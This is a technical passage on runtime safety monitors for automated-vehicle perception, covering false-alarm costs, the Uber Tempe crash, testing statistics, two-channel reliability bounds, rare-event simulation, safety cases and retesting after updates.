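A brief loss of speed is also milder than the example vehicle's full stop. If a car loses 15 mph evenly over two seconds, a following car that keeps its speed gets 6.7 metres closer. The danger is over if the driver in front then accelerates. When a vehicle brakes to a standstill, the car behind keeps getting closer until its driver reacts.

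Needless emergency braking, which is harder and more sudden, has a worse record. When NHTSA expanded an inquiry into about 3 million Hondas in April 2024, it had 2,876 complaints, according to CBT News. A copy of the agency's document published by autoevolution (2024) lists 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. A separate NHTSA inquiry into the Honda Insight and Passport had 475 reports, with three crashes and eight injuries. The ratios of crashes to complaints are 1.6% and 0.6%. These aren't estimates of q, because a driver who has crashed is far more likely to complain than one who was only startled, but they suggest that the Tesla result shouldn't be applied to a fallback that brakes hard.

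### Lost time and blocked traffic

Most needless stops hurt nobody, but they waste time. If each stop takes 20 seconds, A's 30 false alarms use up ten minutes of every hour, and B's use up ten seconds. Availability Cost measures this loss for the vehicle itself. The cars behind also lose time, and a stopped vehicle may block a junction or delay an ambulance.

A simple way to account for needless stops is to divide their number by the net number of collisions prevented. For A, this gives 30 / 0.00006 = 500,000 needless stops per collision prevented, and for B, 0.5 / 0.000625 = 800. The same calculation can help choose a threshold. Moving B from the high to the medium threshold prevents 4.5 more collisions per 100,000 hours but adds 450,000 stops, or 100,000 for each extra collision prevented. An operator could reasonably reject this change even though it makes the vehicle safer.

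Other people may also have to change their behaviour to suit an alarm. Winder and Kuchar mention that pilots are discouraged from climbing or descending fast just before they level off, because this can trigger false TCAS alerts. The alarm's own statistics don't include such burdens, and the lower number of false alerts may even look like an improvement in the system.

### When people stop listening

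If the fallback depends on a person, false alarms also make justified ones less effective. Someone supervising A would hear about 7,500 false alarms for every timely alarm about a real fault, compared with about 71 for B. If B's operator acts on only half of all alarms after a few weeks, collisions rise from 37.5 to 69 per 100,000 hours. The needless stops cause only 0.5 collisions over the same number of hours, so the loss of trust does about 60 times as much harm.

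Pilots don't always follow alerts either. They have delayed their response or not followed commands exactly (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*). In the TCAS simulations, when one of two pilots ignored the advice, unresolved risk was about four times as high and induced risk about 14 times as high.

Trust depends on whether people think an alert was wrong, and they can be mistaken. Winder and Kuchar point out that once an alert has changed what happens, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If a car brakes for a pedestrian the driver never saw, the driver may remember it as a false alarm. Showing the driver why the car stopped could therefore preserve trust without changing the monitor.

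People also silence or ignore alarms that go off too often. In 1987, an Iraqi jet attacked a US warship near Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. Someone had silenced the ship's radar alarm because its frequent beeping was annoying, and the radar operator was looking away when a visual warning of the jet appeared. At Y-12, a US site that stores weapons-grade uranium, guards ignored an alarm that intruders had set off, because the site had hundreds of false alarms a month.

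In automated driving, developers can do the same thing in software. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. That system's emergency braking was also off, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", as the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported from the preliminary findings.

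According to the final report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, the system held back braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to act. Uber had introduced this delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The system didn't notify the operator that it was holding back.

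In the Tempe crash, the delay lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. Based on the speeds in the report, the impact speed would have been about 18 mph if the car had braked at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² from the start of the delay and the brakes had acted at once. The system also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph. When the system couldn't avoid a collision within these limits, it was designed to slow the car only gradually and sound an alert.

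In the formula's terms, Uber accepted a lower d and s in exchange for a lower λ_a. That can be a sound choice if the fallback is dangerous and someone else is ready to act. Uber relied on an operator, who was looking down shortly before the crash. After the crash, Uber changed the system to brake as hard as it is allowed to even when braking can only reduce the impact.

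## How much testing a safety claim needs

The comparison of monitors A and B assumed that every input was known. In practice, developers have to estimate fault rates, detection rates and collision risks by counting events, and safer vehicles produce fewer events to count.

### When nothing happens

Suppose that a vehicle drives n hours without a collision. If collisions occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λn), which shrinks as λ grows. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of λ at which that chance would be only 5%:

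e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n.

With monitor B, the example vehicle should have 0.000375 collisions an hour. Confirming that the rate is no higher takes 3 / 0.000375 = 8,000 hours without a collision. Confirming that a vehicle meets the EU's indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour takes 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years for 1,000 vehicles driving day and night.

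Demanding a clean record is harsh on vehicles that only just meet the limit. If the true rate is exactly 0.000375, the chance of finishing 8,000 hours without a collision is only 5%. To pass nine times out of ten, the vehicle would need a rate about 28 times lower. A more practical plan allows for some collisions, at the price of a higher upper limit:

| Collisions in n hours | 95% upper limit on the hourly rate |
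|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n |
| 1 | 4.7 / n |
| 3 | 7.8 / n |
| 6 | 11.8 / n |
| 10 | 17.0 / n |

Without a monitor, the example vehicle has 0.001 collisions an hour. If it had six collisions in 12,000 hours with monitor B, the upper limit on its collision rate would be 0.00098 an hour, just low enough to show that the monitor helps. At the rate expected with B, the vehicle would have six or fewer collisions in 12,000 hours about 83% of the time.

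These limits hold only for the software version and conditions tested. If the 12,000 hours all fall in summer, they provide no evidence about performance in snow.

### The classic calculation for driverless cars

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how many miles a driverless car would need to drive to demonstrate its safety relative to human drivers. It uses 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

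| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for humans, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for humans, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

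The last row allows a 20% chance that the test misses the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5, 400 and about 500 years to cover the distances in the deaths column. Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic because they are calculated as if the human rate were fixed and exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

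Their formula for the last row also works for monitors. If r₀ is the collision rate without a monitor and r₁ the rate with one, the test needs

hours = r₁ × (2.49 / (r₀ − r₁))².

Monitor A lowers the collision rate from 0.001 to 0.00094, and detecting that reduction takes about 1.6 million hours. For Monitor B, the formula gives only 5,900 hours, which is too few. B's vehicle would have about two collisions in that time, and the formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that doesn't work for such small counts. The exact chance of a convincing result in 5,900 hours is 35%, not 80%, so the plan above uses 12,000 hours.

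*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes this objection to mileage estimates by RAND (Kalra and Paddock's employer), Mobileye and Volvo, and proposes limits for zero to ten fatal crashes instead. The objection hardly affects the figures of 11 billion and 275 million miles, because the first would include about 100 deaths and Kalra and Paddock used an exact formula for the second.

Fleets have since covered distances that seemed out of reach in 2016. In earlier figures covering about 170 million driverless miles, Waymo reported 35 fewer crashes with a death or serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 92% reduction. That means about three crashes instead of 38. The upper limit for three events is 7.8, so chance can't explain the difference. That distance is not enough for deaths alone. Human drivers would have caused only about two deaths at the 2013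 rate, and the table requires 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's latest total of 271.3 million miles is still slightly too short.

### Counting faults instead of hours

The more separate faults developers observe, the more precisely they can estimate the in-time detection rate. The example vehicle has one dangerous fault in 100 hours, so collecting 100 natural faults takes 10,000 hours. If monitor B catches 70 of them in time, the 95% interval for its detection rate is roughly 60% to 78%. With the other inputs unchanged, that range corresponds to 30 to 47 collisions per 100,000 hours.

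Narrowing the interval to three percentage points on either side would take about 900 faults, or 90,000 hours. Showing that a monitor misses at most one fault in 1,000 takes 3,000 faults with no misses, or 300,000 hours. A hundred faults from the same tunnel provide much less evidence than a hundred from different places.

False alarms are much easier to measure because there are so many. B raises one every two hours, so 100 hours of testing yield about 50, which gives a 95% interval for the rate of 0.37 to 0.66 an hour. A test report can therefore contain a precise false alarm rate and a very uncertain detection rate.

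### Why multiplying two rates can fail

Because missed faults are rare, developers may be tempted to estimate their rate by separately measuring how often perception fails and what share of failures the monitor misses, then multiplying the two. Measuring either number takes far less testing than measuring the rate of missed faults directly.

The product is correct if the miss rate comes from the faults that perception really produces, in their natural proportions. Testers often measure it on other data, for example by adding faults at random moments of ordinary drives. Suppose that 10% of the example vehicle's driving is in hard conditions, such as fog or low sun, but half of its dangerous faults occur there. In 1,000 hours, monitor B then has these results:

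| Conditions | Hours | Dangerous faults | Caught in time | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 5 | 95% | 0.25 |
| Hard | 100 | 5 | 45% | 2.75 |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 70% | 3 |

If testers add faults evenly over the driving time, 90% of them fall in easy conditions, and the monitor catches 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90% of them. Multiplying the 10 faults per 1,000 hours by the 10% miss rate gives 1 missed fault per 1,000 hours, a third of the true number. The estimate is too low because the detector and the monitor tend to fail together, since fog that hides a pedestrian from the detector also obscures the image the monitor checks.

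Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, derive the general rule for a primary component and a checker that looks for its errors. Translated to faults per 1,000 hours, it is

missed faults = fault rate × (1 − average detection rate) − covariance.

The average runs over all driving, not just the faults. The covariance measures whether the monitor does better or worse where faults are common, and here it is −2, so the result is 10 × 0.1 + 2 = 3. (Popov and Strigini call the detection rate "coverage", which has a different meaning in selective classification.)

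The covariance can also be positive. If B caught 95% of faults in hard conditions and 45% in easy ones, the average detection rate would be 50%, and the shortcut would predict five missed faults when the true number is three. As Popov and Strigini point out, the product isn't a cautious bound, because nobody knows in advance whether it will be too high or too low.

### A monitor that may be perfect

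Multiplying is legitimate in one case. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) considers a complex channel that will sometimes fail and a channel so simple that it may contain no design faults. The paper starts from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The second has simple, hard-wired circuits.

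If P_A is the chance that the complex channel fails on a given demand, and P_B the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, then

chance that both fail ≤ P_A × P_B.

The multiplication is valid because a design flaw is either present in the simple channel or absent from it, whatever the demand. A failure of the complex channel on one particular demand therefore provides no information about whether the flaw exists. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does.

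They then add a term C for mistakes that affect both channels, such as wrong requirements. With C = 10⁻⁵ and both P_A and P_B at 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of it comes from C, so improving either channel would hardly lower the bound.

For a component with a monitor, the corresponding bound is

undetected failures per hour ≤ M + F × P,

where F is the component's failure rate, P the chance that the monitor is imperfect, and M the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor. For the example vehicle, F is 0.01 dangerous faults an hour, and a P of 0.001 would reduce the second term to 10⁻⁵.

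P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, not its miss rate. Monitor B misses 30% of faults, so it is certainly imperfect. P is therefore 1, and adding B does not lower the bound. A single missed fault in testing disproves a claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel. They expect such claims only for very simple software, preferably with a computer-checked proof that it meets its specification. The factory robot's rule, which compares braking distance with a laser reading, might qualify, but a neural network that flags suspicious camera images can't, because nobody can write down exactly which images it should flag.

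A monitor that provably meets its specification can still check the wrong thing. In 1997, an Airbus A300 on American Airlines Flight 903 stalled several times in a row. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. It worked as specified, so proving it correct would not have prevented the reset.

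A safety case needs a separate claim that the monitor never raises a false alarm. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the chance of this claim being wrong may have to be as low as one in a million, unless a false alarm does little harm.

### Retraining changes what the monitor catches

A perception update can change the monitor's miss rate as well as the fault rate. Developers who update perception every few weeks have more reason to want the shortcut, which would let them measure the monitor once and then update only the fault rate. Suppose an update to the example vehicle removes all five faults in easy conditions but adds one in hard conditions. Dangerous faults fall from 10 to 6 per 1,000 hours. With the old miss rate of 30%, the developers would expect 1.8 missed faults. But all six faults are now in hard conditions, where monitor B misses 55%, so it misses 6 × 55% = 3.3, slightly more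 than the 3 before the update.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in the CARLA simulator. They saved five versions of a driving network during training and ran each on 2,400 trips, with four levels of traffic. The monitor used a laser scanner, a sensor the network didn't have, and braked if the car came too close to an obstacle. These are the results for the second and fifth versions:

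| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic: crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles: crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

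In the heavier traffic, the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes without the monitor but 18% more with it. It had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. Averaged over all traffic levels, the fifth version with the monitor had 0.174 crashes per kilometre. Multiplying its crash rate without the monitor by the miss rate from the second version would have given 0.107, which is 39% too low.

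The 18% increase by itself could be due to chance, because each version had at most 600 crashes at each traffic level. But crashes with the monitor rose at all four levels, and the share the monitor prevented fell by 14 to 19 percentage points. The loss of detection is therefore much better established than the exact increase in crashes.

The experiment has other limits. The network drove the car directly from sensor data, so the results concern the whole driving system, not perception alone. It also crashed every one to three kilometres. The monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before a known crash, so its false alarms could do no harm. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Using a separate sensor didn't prevent the effect. Its existence is enough reason to check an old detection rate before reusing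 it.

### Adding faults on purpose

If natural faults are too rare, testers can create them, for example by dirtying the camera or adding fog to recorded images. The resulting detection rate is valid on the road only to the extent that the artificial faults match natural ones. Popov and Strigini note that engineers can test how a computer copes with cosmic rays by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same kind. Errors then occur more often, but there is no reason to expect their mix to change, so the measured detection rate should carry over. They contrast this with faults in software design, where nobody knows the natural mix that the artificial faults should imitate.

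Faults in perception are somewhere in between. Testers can imitate dirt on a lens fairly well, and service records show how often lenses get dirty. But testers can't reproduce whatever makes a network miss a particular pedestrian in good light. Nearly any monitor will look excellent if the artificial faults are mostly black frames.

Popov and Strigini argue that tests with artificial faults can't predict absolute detection rates. They also don't trust these tests to rank products, since each product has its own natural faults and the artificial ones may suit one monitor better than another. Many researchers accept the first point but still trust the tests for ranking. Even so, artificial faults are very useful for finding weaknesses. A monitor that fails to detect a covered lens needs fixing, even if lenses are rarely covered on the road.

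### Simulating rare events

Simulation can concentrate on rare events and then correct for having done so. The most common method is importance sampling. Suppose that a dangerous fault occurs in one drive out of 1,000 and that 5% of such drives end in a collision despite the monitor. The chance of a collision is then one in 20,000 drives. Importance sampling estimates it as follows:

1. Make the fault far more common in the simulator than in reality, for example in half of all drives.
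2. Give each drive a weight, which is its probability in reality divided by its probability in the simulator. Drives with a fault get 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and drives without one get 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2.
3. Add up the weights of all drives that end in a collision, and divide by the number of drives.

In 4,000 simulated drives, about 100 end in a collision. The estimated collision probability is 100 × 0.002 / 4,000 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary simulation would need 2 million drives for the same precision, so this method needs about 500 times fewer. The simulator should still include drives without a fault, because false alarms can cause collisions too.

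A second method, called splitting, suits dangers that build up gradually. Testers define stages, such as being three, two and one seconds from a collision. When a run reaches a new stage, they save its state and start several new runs from there, each with different random events. With two stages, if 2% of runs reach the first, 5% of those reach the second, and 5% of those end in a collision, the total chance is again 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 20,000. Estimating this chance with a 10% error would take about 26,000 partial runs if the runs were independent. Runs that start from the same state resemble each other, so the real number is higher.

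Neither method can correct a wrong simulator. If the fault occurs in one out of 200 real drives, the estimate above is five times too low, yet its standard error is still 10%. The estimate is also too low, again with no change in the standard error, if real drivers behind the vehicle react more slowly than simulated ones. Testers will never see a type of fault that the simulator doesn't contain, however many drives they run.

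An estimate can also look precise while leaving out much of the risk. Suppose glare and dirt each cause half of all collisions, but testers raise only the rate of glare in simulation. Dirt may then cause no simulated collisions, and the estimate will omit half the risk. Testers should therefore compare the simulated fault rates and detection rates with road data, at least for the more common faults, and repeat the calculation with less favourable values for the rest.

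### Using what is already known

The 3/n rule uses only the results of the test drives. Developers usually have other evidence, such as closed-loop tests and a design review, and Bayesian inference can combine it with the driving record. However, an optimistic starting assumption can then determine the result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, therefore use a conservative version, in which assessors state only a few limited beliefs and the method makes the least favourable assumptions about everything else.

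Here is a simple case. Before any test drives, an assessor has confidence c that the collision rate is at most a tenth of the limit L, and no other opinion. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is either exactly L/10 or just above L. After n hours without a collision, the confidence that the vehicle meets the limit is then at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − c) / c) × e^(−0.9 × L × n)).

With the limit at 0.000375, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after this much driving:

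| Confidence before driving | Hours without a collision |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2,200 |
| 50% | 8,700 |
| 10% | 15,200 |

Good earlier evidence can save most of the 8,000 hours of driving. A sceptic needs more driving than the 3/n rule requires, so that rule isn't always the cautious choice. The method also doesn't make the most ambitious claims practical to test. For a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, an assessor who starts out 90% confident still needs 8.3 million hours. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. One of them adds in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence beforehand. Assuming 90% therefore helps only a developer who can justify it.

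### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. As Hodge and colleagues describe it, developers derive requirements for each component from the hazards of the whole system and collect evidence that the component meets them. The case must be approved before the system goes into service and maintained for as long as the system runs.

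There is no standard list of what to measure for a perception monitor. In slides on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, Bondavalli (2024) still lists as questions which safety metrics developers should measure and what values would be acceptable. For the example vehicle with monitor B, part of the argument could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence before release | Check in service |
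|---|---|---|
| At most one dangerous perception fault per 100 hours | Labelled recordings of whole drives | Random stretches of driving, analysed afterwards |
| The monitor catches at least 60% of them in time | 70 of 100 natural faults | The same stretches, plus every collision and near miss |
| At most one false alarm every two hours | Shadow-mode test | Log of alarms |
| The fallback prevents 90% of collisions after a timely alarm | Closed-loop tests, measured braking delay | Outcome of each justified stop |
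| At most one needless stop in 100,000 causes a collision | Simulated traffic, which is weak evidence | Rear-end collisions and hard braking by vehicles behind |

The checks in the last column matter because several of the claims rest on little evidence at release. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls such checks safety performance indicators and links each one to a claim in the safety case. If an indicator is violated, part of the safety argument is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

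Developers should decide in advance what counts as a violation. If the true rate is one false alarm every two hours, the chance of 63 or more in 100 hours is below 5%, so 63 is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If developers check every week, they need a stricter trigger, because this one would go off by chance about one week in twenty.

Missed faults take much longer to show up. Suppose a fleet drives 30,000 hours a month and the operator analyses 1% of that. Each month's sample of 300 hours will contain about one missed dangerous fault, so it could take many months to notice that the rate had doubled. Analysing more of the driving in fog and low sun would find more missed faults, but the operator would then need to weight the results by how common those conditions are to estimate the overall rate.

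The monitor's alarms are also evidence about the safety claim. According to *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), the response to an alarm may include considering how it affects the safety case, as well as switching to a fallback. If most alarms come from one new type of road sign, for example, the claim about the vehicle's operating conditions probably needs revising.

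### What to retest after an update

Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures are valid only for one perception model in one set of operating conditions. Taken strictly, every update would send the 8,000 hours back to zero. But an update rarely affects every claim in the safety case, and tracing which ones it affects has become a research topic of its own, as in *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (2022). For a perception monitor, the main cases are these:

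| Change | What to test again | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Perception network | Fault rate, alarm threshold, detection rate, false alarms, closed-loop tests | Braking delay, harm from needless stops |
| Monitor or its threshold | Detection rate, false alarms, closed-loop tests | Fault rate |
| Planner | Which errors count as dangerous, and everything that depends on those labels | Recordings and raw alarm scores |
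| Brakes or fallback | Alarm deadlines, success of the fallback, harm from needless stops | Raw alarm times |
| New city or season | How common each condition is, and all rates in new conditions | Rates in familiar conditions, after a spot check |

Replacing the perception network requires the most retesting of any change. The old collection of faults becomes much less useful, because the new network will handle some of them correctly and make errors elsewhere. Developers can run the new network on all their recorded drives, but they need labels for the whole recordings, not just for the places where the old network failed.

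According to Popov and Strigini's analysis, an update to perception is guaranteed not to increase the number of missed faults only if it creates no errors where the old version was right. Developers should therefore first list every stretch of recorded driving on which the old network was right and the new one is wrong, then check how many of these new faults the monitor catches in time. In the made-up update above, this comparison would find the one new fault in hard conditions, which the drop from ten faults to six hides.

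Recordings can't replace all new driving, so it makes sense to release an update to a few vehicles first. Fifty vehicles driving ten hours a day reach 8,000 hours in 16 days. At monitor B's expected rate, they would have about three collisions in that time. Eight or more would happen by chance in only about one in 80 such trials. If the vehicles have that many, the operator can go back to the old version before the rest of the fleet gets the update.
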